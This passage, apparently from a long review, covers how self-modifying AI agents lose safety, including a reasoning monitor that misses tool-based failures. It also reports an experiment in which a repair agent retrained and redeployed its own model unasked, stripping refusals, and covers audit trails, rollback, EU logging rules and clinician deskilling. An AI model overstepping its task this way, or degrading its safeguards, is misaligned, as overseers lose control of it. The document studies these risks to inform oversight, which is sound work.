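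The modified assistants were more capable, completing 47.2% of the new tasks against 35.7% for their twins. They also behaved unsafely in 43.9% of the tests, while the twins never did. The twins' zero is partly a product of the method, because software rewrote the test tasks to find ones where the modified assistant failed and its twin stayed safe. Across all the candidate tasks the search tried, the modified assistants failed in 32% and the twins in 24%. This eight-point gap is a better guide to the effect, although it too comes from a search for failures.

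In the selected tests, the unsafe rate ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 61% for Kimi K2.5. Changes to tools did the most damage. One assistant wrote a tool that hid personal details only if the caller asked, when it should have hidden them by default. Changes to instructions often failed because the assistant had turned a local preference into a rule for all future tasks, which then overrode a safety instruction at the top of the file.

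Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning before it acts. On Kimi K2.5, the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures from memory or instructions, but only 55% of those from tools. An agent's reasoning about calling a tool can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code.

Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 683 papers, describe a pattern common to such failures, in which information that was legitimate in its original context becomes unsafe when the system gives it more reach or authority. This explains why so many of the changes look harmless when read. The assistant's rule, for example, may have been right for the task that produced it.

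### Self-modification that kept its safety

The clearest contrary evidence comes from *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which language models repeatedly edited small programs that check whether an agent has permission to act, for instance before it opens a file or uses a tool. The original programs were correct but resource-intensive, and in many of the tests the models tried to reduce the resources they used.

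After 12 rounds, two arrangements ended with fully correct programs. One ran the full set of tests on every new version. The other could also go back to an earlier version if that version passed the current tests. Both cut the cost of running the programs by more than 43% on average, excluding the cost of testing. The researchers also checked that the programs completed the work they were allowed to do, so the programs did not become safe by refusing everything.

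So a system can improve itself substantially without becoming less safe, at least where someone can write down exactly what is allowed. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed how such an improvement can later become unsafe. Suppose a program checks a user's permission before every action. A more efficient version stores the answer and checks again only when the version number of the user's access token (a digital pass) changes. This version passes every test. Later the organisation lets one person delegate permission to another. If the first person loses access, the second should lose it too, but the second person's token does not change. The more efficient version therefore keeps acting for the second person, while the original stops.

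When the researchers introduced rules of this kind, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised became unsafe. Every original program remained correct, as did the programs that Qwen3 Coder had edited. Those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to err by blocking permitted work.

The outcome then depended on how the system chose which version to run. Systems that ranked stored versions by their old test scores kept an unsafe program in use in 22 of 48 runs, even though the archive held a correct one each time. Retesting under the new rules removed all 22 failures, but new combinations of events still exposed a few unsafe programs. The researchers also found that a common default, keeping the current version when every proposed replacement fails, can leave a program running after tests have shown it to be unsafe.

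The triage assistant could go wrong in the same way without changing. One of its instructions might be safe because the hospital's overnight heart clinic sees patients within hours. If the hospital closed that clinic, the instruction would become dangerous, and the assistant's old test results would not reflect the closure.

### An agent that retrained its own model without being asked

In the experiments so far, researchers deliberately set up the self-modification. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes an agent that changed its own model during a routine repair. Irregular sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in risks like this one.

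In the set-up, the same model powered an application that translated plain English into an invented query language called kelp and the coding agent that maintained the application. The application got every kelp query in the test set wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training or replacing the model.

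The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights and a set of training tools, and it could deploy new versions. It decided that the model was causing the errors, retrained it, and deployed the new version, which then powered both the application and future instances of the agent.

Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, although they were less reliable at completing the update. Irregular also showed that an agent's retraining can remove a model's learned refusals in every service that shares the model. In another test, the retrained model learned sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source.

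An agent need not be hostile or ambitious to do this. Retraining is an ordinary way to teach a model a language it does not know, and Irregular had given the agent access to everything it needed. The experiment therefore shows that this can happen under favourable conditions, but provides little evidence of how often it happens in real companies. Still, an organisation could own a self-modifying system without having decided to build one. If the organisation classes the agent as a maintenance tool in its change control, nobody may think to ask whether the agent can alter the model. Removing the agent's permission to install new weights would be a simple precaution.

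### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most of these studies used language models to judge whether behaviour was safe, and these judges make mistakes. In *SEABench*, Kimi K2.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. Mao and colleagues checked their results more carefully by having three people label 450 runs. A second automated judge agreed with the majority of the people 93.6% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with each other. A judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient shifts the scores before and after a change in the same direction, so the finding that safety fell is more reliable than any exact percentage.

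Evidence from real use is scarce. LinkedIn's trial of its support agent found no rise in moderation incidents, but the agent worked under fixed business rules and kept no hidden memory. Chen and colleagues discuss the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents as a case for tracing how information spreads between systems, but do not treat self-modification as its cause.

Publication habits probably also bias the evidence. Researchers looking for safety failures report the ones they find, while Das and colleagues point out that much of the work on building self-improving agents is mainly about capability. Nobody can yet say what share of deployed self-modifying systems has become less safe, or by how much.

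Gong and colleagues caution that researchers can't show that harm builds up over time by comparing only the first and last versions of a system, because either a steady decline or one bad update could explain the difference. They have to examine the versions in between. Researchers did this in the self-training and refund experiments, and found a steady decline in one and a single bad update in the other.

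### What this means for the three views of approval

Agents adopted harmful changes when no check was in place, which is a fair argument for requiring approval of each change. But a reviewer who only read the changes would often have missed the danger. They would have seen a list of programming tips, a workflow that writes three answers, or a note about a satisfied customer. The danger appeared only when researchers tested how the agent behaved with the change in place. A physician who approves the triage assistant's drafts would therefore need results from such tests alongside the text, including tests of abilities that the draft does not mention.

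The results suggest that a plan approved in advance should tightly limit what the system may change. A plan that used the agent's permissions to keep the model's weights fixed would have prevented the retraining in Irregular's experiment, and one that put the refund policy outside the agent's control would have prevented the refund collapse. The plan has to count saved memories and tools as changes, since an owner might regard them as normal operation. It also needs to list the outside conditions it assumes, so that a new permission rule or a closed clinic triggers fresh tests.

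The best result for automated acceptance comes from the permission-checking programs, which became much cheaper and ended fully correct with only tests to check the changes. However, those tests measured safety directly, and someone had first defined exactly what the programs were allowed to do. The tests also need to run often on the live system, because the refund agent went from stable to unsafe within ten rounds. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* treats it as an open question whether a system can stay safe through many cycles without human input.

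## Whether changes can be traced and undone

When a self-modifying system starts doing harm, its owner has to find the change responsible and remove it. Both tasks depend on records. Stanford Law School observes that each cycle of self-modification can overwrite the records that connect an output to a decision and a responsible person. A manager who wants to audit the system may then have nothing to examine.

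Suppose the triage assistant adopts its rule about patients under forty at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday. That afternoon a 36-year-old woman arrives with chest discomfort and normal vital signs. The assistant suggests that she can wait, the nurse agrees, and after four hours she goes home. On Thursday of the following week, another hospital diagnoses her with a serious heart condition. By then the nightly program has overwritten the assistant's instructions nine times since her visit.

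### What an audit trail must hold

An audit trail is a record that an outsider can use to reconstruct what changed, when, why and on whose authority. The table compares two records the hospital might have when an investigator asks about the woman's case.

| Question | A record that fails | A record that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Which instructions did the assistant follow? | Today's file, with the time of the last save | A copy of every version, the times it was live, and a version number on each suggestion |
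| Which model read them? | The supplier's general product name | The dated model version and its settings, or a copy of the weights if the hospital runs its own model |
| What else did the assistant use? | No entry | The versions of its tools and reference data, and any stored notes it retrieved |
| Why did the instructions change? | "Update completed, 02:04" | Monday's cases and ratings, both drafts, and the estimates the program used to choose between them |
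| How did the draft do in tests? | "Passed" | The test cases, pass marks and results, with patients under forty shown separately |
| Who authorised the change? | The name of the program's account | The physician who approved it, or the standing rule that admitted it and the person who approved that rule |
| What did the nurse do? | A rating of five | The suggestion as the nurse saw it, the nurse's decision, and any reason given |
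| Could someone have edited the record? | Yes, and so could the nightly program | Only by leaving a detectable break |

The investigator could not learn from the failing record that a rule about age had ever existed. Yet the record has an entry for every night, so someone who asked only whether the hospital logs its updates would be satisfied.

LinkedIn's support agent shows that a company can keep much of the record needed to trace changes to a system in production. Wang and colleagues describe dated snapshots of the help articles the agent searches. Each refresh points the agent to the newest snapshot and leaves the older ones in place, so engineers can later search the same articles the agent used. The system also stores its evaluation scores in a form that engineers can replay.

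Replaying a case will not always reproduce the original answer, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The record therefore has to include the original suggestion. Replays can still help find the cause. The investigator could run the woman's case a hundred times with the old instructions and a hundred times with the new ones. If the assistant marked her as urgent 90 times with the old instructions and five times with the new, the change was very probably responsible.

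The row about the nurse is easy to leave out. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are insufficient when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised, and a log of the software alone records neither. In the woman's case, it matters whether the nurse examined her before agreeing with the suggestion or just accepted it between two other patients.

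Protection against later editing usually relies on digital fingerprints. A function H turns any text into a short code, and changing a single character of the text produces a different code. Each log entry eᵢ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters Tuesday's entry, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the fingerprints, so the hospital should regularly send the latest one to an outside party. Fingerprints do not prevent false entries from being written, so the nightly program also has to be kept from accessing the part of the system that writes the log.

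In Tallam's study of self-modifying agents, the rule for judging one experiment went into a project file two days before the run, but the file was in a private repository, so outsiders had only the author's word for the date. Tallam disclosed this and later deposited the files in a public archive. The deposit protects the files from then on, but it cannot independently prove when the earlier entries were made. Similarly, if an organisation first releases its internal log after an accident, outsiders have only its word for when the entries were made.

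### Layers that are harder to govern

Even with a complete record, some changes are harder to understand and reverse than others. Tallam's layered mutability framework divides an agent into five layers. Pretraining gives the model its basic abilities, and alignment training shapes its habits, such as which requests it refuses. The other three layers are the agent's written self-description, its memory, and any changes to its weights during use.

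Each layer gets four scores between 0 and 1. They measure how often the layer changes (μ), how visible it is to overseers (o), how easily they can reverse a change (r), and how strongly the layer affects the agent's later behaviour and other layers (c). A formula combines them into a "governance load", a rough measure of how much trouble the layer gives its overseers:

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + ε)

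The constant ε, here 0.05, keeps the result finite when a layer is almost invisible. For memory, the calculation is

g = 0.70 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.35) / (0.55 + 0.05) = 0.364 / 0.60 ≈ 0.61

| Layer | Rate of change (μ) | Effect on the rest (c) | Reversibility (r) | Visibility (o) | Load (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Alignment training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
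| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights changed in use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Tallam chose these values to show how the formula works and did not measure them on any system. The self-description changes most often but has the lowest load, because anyone can read it, compare it with the last version and restore that version.

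The formula is more useful for comparing remedies than for ranking layers. If the owner made memory perfectly visible, memory's load would fall from 0.61 to 0.35. If the owner kept dated copies, raising reversibility to 0.90, the load would fall to 0.09. The low reversibility score for weights seems to assume that the owner keeps no copies. With stored versions and a reversibility of 0.90, the load for weights would fall from 0.90 to 0.10, so much of the difficulty depends on what the owner saves.

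The framework also separates the drift that happens from the drift that overseers can see. Total drift between two dates is a weighted sum of the changes in all five layers:

D = Σ αₗ dₗ

Here dₗ is the distance that layer *l* has moved, and αₗ is its importance for safety. Observable drift covers only what overseers can inspect. The danger is greatest when total drift grows much faster than observable drift, for example when a supplier replaces the model without notice and the instruction file stays the same.

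Because the layers affect one another, Tallam expects a ratchet, in which restoring one layer works less well the longer the owner waits. For example, if the owner restores the original self-description, the memories shaped by the edited version remain.

### An experiment in partial rollback

Tallam tested this on an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The agent's original self-description contained instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty, while the edited version contained instructions to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. In two conditions, the agent also had a memory from conversations in which users repeatedly asked for quick, confident answers. One user asked it to remember that the team valued speed over completeness.

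The agent then advised on five ambiguous workplace problems, such as a suspicious payment and an urgent, barely tested software fix. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7 on how strongly they showed the decisive style and how well they matched the current self-description.

| Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Match with self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
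| Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored after the edit | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Restoring the description did not restore the behaviour. The share of the shift that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

or 68%. Someone who checked the description after the rollback would have read that the agent was careful, while its advice was still mostly decisive.

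The experiment was small, with one model family and five tasks, and a language model served as the judge. It also had no control condition in which the agent kept its original description and had the same conversations. The users had asked for speed, so the agent might have stored and followed those requests even if nobody had edited its description. The result is good evidence that a memory can override a restored description, but weaker evidence that the earlier edit shaped the memory.

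A second test ran two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on ten tasks. It measured how far the meaning of each answer had moved from the original agent's answer, without using a judge model. After the rollback, 78% of the movement remained for one model and 80% for the other. However, the memory in this test was a fixed set of fifty unrelated technical questions and answers, and Tallam acknowledges that almost any addition to what the model reads might move its answers this far. The test therefore cannot show that memory preserved the effect of the edit.

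Both tests concern partial rollback. If the owner of such an agent restores the description and clears the memory, the model receives exactly what it received before the edit, so any lasting difference disappears. An owner who keeps dated copies of every layer can restore them together, but loses anything useful the agent has learned since the copies were made.

### Undoing a change at the hospital

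Some parts of a system take longer to restore than others. Rebuilding a corrupted search index for LinkedIn's support agent took hours. According to Wang and colleagues, engineers could cut recovery to minutes by redirecting the affected searches to content they knew to be safe. A rollback plan therefore needs to include a safe way to keep the system running during repairs.

The hospital can restore the triage assistant's instruction file in seconds, but this does not restore the staff's earlier habits, and the rule about patients under forty could easily come back. If nurses who have grown used to the rule keep giving low ratings when the assistant marks younger patients as urgent, the nightly program will probably draft it again. The hospital would have to pause the program, or block that draft, until it had discussed the mistake with the staff.

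The hospital also has to find the affected patients. If the rule applied to five people a day for thirty days, the hospital needs to contact about 150. With copies of the instructions and the dates each version was live, it can identify them by age, symptom and vital signs. If the nightly program overwrote the text, nobody knows which group the rule affected, and the search starts with all 6,000 patients the department saw that month.

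### When the supplier makes the change

In an early study of how a supplier's model can change, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while performance improved on questions that require combining several facts.

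Abraham and Bucknall found that suppliers now commonly offer fixed versions of their models. A hospital can therefore choose one and record it. But the supplier can still change the filters and hidden instructions around the model, and Facchini found that it may retire the version without notice.

When a supplier retires a model, changes become harder to trace and undo. The hospital may have a complete log but name in it a model that only the supplier can still run. It can read what the assistant suggested to the woman, but can no longer rerun her case or return to the old model if the new one does badly. A hospital that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep a copy of the weights, but must then maintain and secure the system itself.

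A customer that rents its model can at least store evidence before the model disappears. Tallam used an OpenAI model that converts text into numbers for comparison, and found that OpenAI offered no dated version of it. Tallam therefore archived the numbers so that others can check the calculations even if the model changes. The hospital could similarly run a fixed set of patient cases on each model version and keep the answers. It could then compare the new model with the old one, though this would not bring the old one back.

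### What obstructs monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST's report AI 800-4, covers several of these difficulties. It collects the experience of people who monitor such systems, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with specialists from more than ten US federal agencies and about 200 outside experts.

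Participants often did not know what to measure or which tools to trust, because accepted standards are lacking. They also reported trouble combining logs from systems spread over many machines. At the hospital, the patient's details might be in the medical record, the instructions on the assistant's server, and the model's activity log with the supplier. An investigator needs a shared case number and reliable timestamps to combine the three records.

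Each party also sees only part of the system. A developer may not know how customers use its model, and customers may not know what is inside it. Companies have little incentive to share what they find, because doing so can expose trade secrets or lead to lawsuits. Participants also described the pace of suppliers' releases as an obstacle, because staff have to work out how to monitor each new feature before using it.

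Recognising drift requires a baseline, a threshold for concern, and correct answers to compare with. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that correct answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. The woman's diagnosis came nine days after her visit and from a different hospital, so it might never have reached the emergency department. One participant asked how monitoring for drift would work if its results quickly led to changes in the system. A self-modifying system is an extreme case of this problem because the ratings that could reveal drift also drive the next change.

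The report lists what practitioners and researchers consider difficult about monitoring. It does not measure how often each obstacle prevents monitoring, and it covers AI systems in general. But none of the obstacles seems likely to be smaller for a system that changes every night.

### What the EU requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses the system.

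Article 12 specifies the minimum contents of logs in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. The article has no such list for triage software. A nightly change to the rules for urgency could plausibly count as a substantial modification, so a log that omitted it would be hard to defend. However, the article does not expressly require a copy of each version of the instructions.

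AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, quotes the rules on keeping logs in its guide for companies. Under Article 19, providers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law says otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on organisations that use the system. Those duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so they do not give the hospital access to logs that its model supplier holds. Six months would be long enough for the woman's case, but too short for many medical complaints, which patients may bring years later.

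Neither article mentions protecting records from editing. AESIA's guide fills part of this gap by advising companies to keep records accurate, complete and free of unauthorised changes, and to make their origin traceable. The guide is not legally binding, and European standards bodies are still working on technical standards for AI logs.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. It also requires high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, even if they were in use earlier and their design has not significantly changed. A public hospital may fall under this rule, while a private one with an older system could remain exempt.

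### Cost, privacy and volume

Critics can reasonably object to the cost of full logging. Participants in the NIST workshops described comprehensive monitoring as expensive, particularly for agents that work on long tasks, and had difficulty finding qualified staff. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept slightly weaker agents or higher running costs so that agents can still be monitored.

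Storage costs vary greatly by layer. If the triage assistant's instructions take up 20 kilobytes, a year of nightly versions takes up about seven megabytes. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so saving a new version every five hours would add nearly a terabyte a day. An owner could reasonably delete some old copies of the weights after a set period, but storage costs don't justify losing a text file. The larger expense is the staff who design the tests and investigate problems, and the hospital needs some of them whether or not it keeps good records.

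Privacy is a harder objection to keeping logs, because a log of the reasons for a medical decision contains medical information. Removing names may not be enough, since times and details of activity can identify a person. Privacy law may also prevent an organisation from sharing the log with an outside investigator. A record that nobody can alter also conflicts with one of AESIA's record-keeping principles, the duty to delete personal data when the organisation no longer needs it.

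The hospital can reduce this conflict by keeping two records. The history of changes would hold the instructions, test results and approvals for many years, with little patient information. The cases would stay in the medical record system under its usual access and deletion rules, and the history would refer to them by number. This works less well for an agent that stores notes on patients, because its memory is both part of the system and a collection of personal data. Once the hospital deletes a note, nobody can fully reconstruct a decision that relied on it.

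An investigator can trace a change without reading the whole log, even though forty note-saving assistants would add 8,000 notes to it a day. In the woman's case, the investigator can go from the suggestion to its version number, and from there to one draft with its tests and its approver. Stanford Law School adds that software can help with the rest of the log, because well-designed self-modifying systems produce the kind of structured data that AI monitoring tools handle best.

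Searching works only when someone already suspects a particular decision. Gradual drift may never produce an obvious case to start from, so Tallam recommends regularly comparing an agent's behaviour with a stored baseline and raising an alert when the total difference grows too large. Monitoring can also miss a change if it checks for the wrong thing. If the hospital's software scans new instructions for any mention of age, it will block the nightly program's drafts that mention age and let the others through. One of those might tell the assistant to give less weight to chest discomfort in patients with no history of illness. The scan would miss this instruction, even though most of the patients affected would be young.

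## Whether professionals keep the skill to judge the system

An experienced physician might well catch a dangerous instruction that a software scan misses. All three views of approval rely on people with this kind of judgement, whether to approve each change, set the limits of a plan or design the tests. But these people may also use the system every day, and people who rely on a machine for a task can lose the ability to do or judge it unaided, which is usually called deskilling.

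### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of this worry. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about people who run industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She described how designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails.

Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. An expert who has only watched the process for a long time may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual after lack of practice has weakened it.

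Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching cannot replace that experience. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Checking an automatic system is also difficult. A company installs one because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is working properly. If the system weighs more information than a person can, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

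This argument is based on studies of plant operators, and it does not measure how fast skill fades. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend heavily on technology, found that machines had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Experiments are needed to establish whether, and how strongly, the ironies apply to doctors who use AI.

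### Two studies of colonoscopy

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for deskilling because doctors perform it often and there is an accepted measure of their skill, the adenoma detection rate. During the procedure, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

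Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. As part of a larger trial, the software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from about three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

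The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. They performed 1,443 examinations without AI, 795 before it was introduced and 648 after. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

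The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this increase in workload might be responsible. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American gastroenterologists, notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. Without those times, nobody can check whether busier doctors hurried. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which Budzyń and colleagues accept could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually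 good period to be followed by a more ordinary one.

With the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%, slightly lower than the doctors' unaided rate before the AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. This is hard to explain by deskilling alone. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex did not capture. Or the doctors may have searched less carefully whether or not the AI was on, and the software made up only part of the loss. In an eye-tracking study that Budzyń and colleagues cite, people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when detection software was on, which would fit the second explanation.

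In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues planned their comparison in advance. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six of the endoscopists had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven were less experienced. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of five millimetres or more.

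| Endoscopists | Finding counted | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | Adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days when the AI was off |
| Norway, 6 experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after its removal |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after its removal |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first and last phases, after adjusting for differences between doctors and, in the less experienced group, between patients. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they observed neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

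This is less reassuring than it sounds. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The less experienced group was also about a year and a half further into the study by then, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced.

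The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital worried about permanent damage, but it would be little help if the AI failed and staff who had relied on it earlier that day had to take over at once.

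*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single studies or weak designs and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right for colonoscopy. Some loss of skill is plausible, but the Polish figure is too uncertain for a hospital to plan around. Both studies tested whether doctors spot something on a screen, which is a different task from judging whether a written rule for patients is safe.

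### Skills that people never acquire

A doctor who has lost a skill may notice being out of practice, and can probably recover it faster than a beginner could learn it. A trainee who has always worked with AI may never have learned the skill, and may not know what is missing. Comparing unaided performance before and after AI arrives can't reveal this problem, because the trainee has never worked without AI.

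Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate*, report that trainees using AI at an Austrian hospital found adenomas in 42.9% of examinations, about the same as experts using AI. Trainees in earlier years, working without AI, found them in 21.5%. The researchers suggest that AI might allow trainees to work without constant direct supervision at an early stage, but they did not test what these trainees could do without the software. In Norway, the less experienced doctors' improvement largely depended on having the tool. If a hospital reduced supervision because trainees performed well with AI, it would remove the people best placed to notice a gap in their unaided skill.

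The evidence on software developers is better, because researchers have randomly assigned them to learn with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI with 26 who did not. On one task, the AI group took about half as long as the others. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, against 85% of the others. At a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, against 4% of the others, and people who cannot remember their own program are poorly placed to judge a change to it.

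But AI can also help people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a randomised study in which students who had access to AI while studying did better on a test they took without it. One study session raised the scores of students without AI by about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), and access to AI raised scores by roughly a further quarter of that amount. A smaller advantage remained a week later.

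How people use the AI may explain much of the difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several such trials, including a set with 1,222 participants in which AI improved immediate performance but worsened later work done without it. Across the trials, people who asked for explanations or hints tended to keep their skills, while those who had the AI produce the answer did worse. But participants chose how to use the AI, so keener learners may simply have asked for more explanations.

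Trainees also learn from their seniors. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports on interviews with software developers about learning with AI. In 12 of 13 accounts, developers no longer asked senior colleagues basic questions because AI answered them. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and overall design. This may save time, but it also gives seniors fewer chances to discover what a junior has misunderstood. A small interview study cannot show how much that matters.

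This distinction affects who will be able to review the triage assistant's changes in ten years. Today's emergency physicians learned to assess chest pain before the assistant existed. Their successors might spend their whole training agreeing or disagreeing with its suggestions, and then become the people who approve its instructions.

### When an update makes experience misleading

A person who keeps every clinical skill can still lose the ability to judge a changing system. Users learn from experience when to rely on a tool and when to check it, but an update can suddenly make that knowledge wrong.

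Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed a way to measure this. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Suppose the old version of a tool is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 85.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
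|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.9. The new version is more accurate overall, but it is wrong on eight cases where users had good reason to trust the old one.

Those eight cases can outweigh the improvement. A nurse might know exactly which 20 of 100 cases the old version gets wrong and handle those correctly without it, so that together they get all 100 right. After the update, the nurse still accepts the tool's answer on the other 80 and is wrong on eight of them. The 13 cases that the tool newly gets right make no difference, because the nurse was already handling them correctly. The team now gets 92 cases right instead of 100, even though the tool alone has improved from 80 to 85.

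Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with paid online workers and describe the test in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a shorter account of the work. The workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned them four cents and accepting bad advice lost them 16, so a worker who always accepted would earn nothing on average. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed, for no gain or loss. To make a profit, they had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

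Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. The workers earned more if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but otherwise they earned less than workers who had kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. The effect might be smaller in a hospital, because the researchers had designed the task so that nobody could become an expert at it, whereas a triage nurse can also use clinical knowledge to catch a new error.

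Ordinary training does little to prevent such errors. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later versions were all more accurate overall, but their compatibility with the earlier ones ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Adding a penalty for new errors during training improved compatibility at first with little loss of accuracy, but further improvements reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the penalty to each user's experience. That would be hard to do for a shared assistant, which gives every nurse the same instructions.

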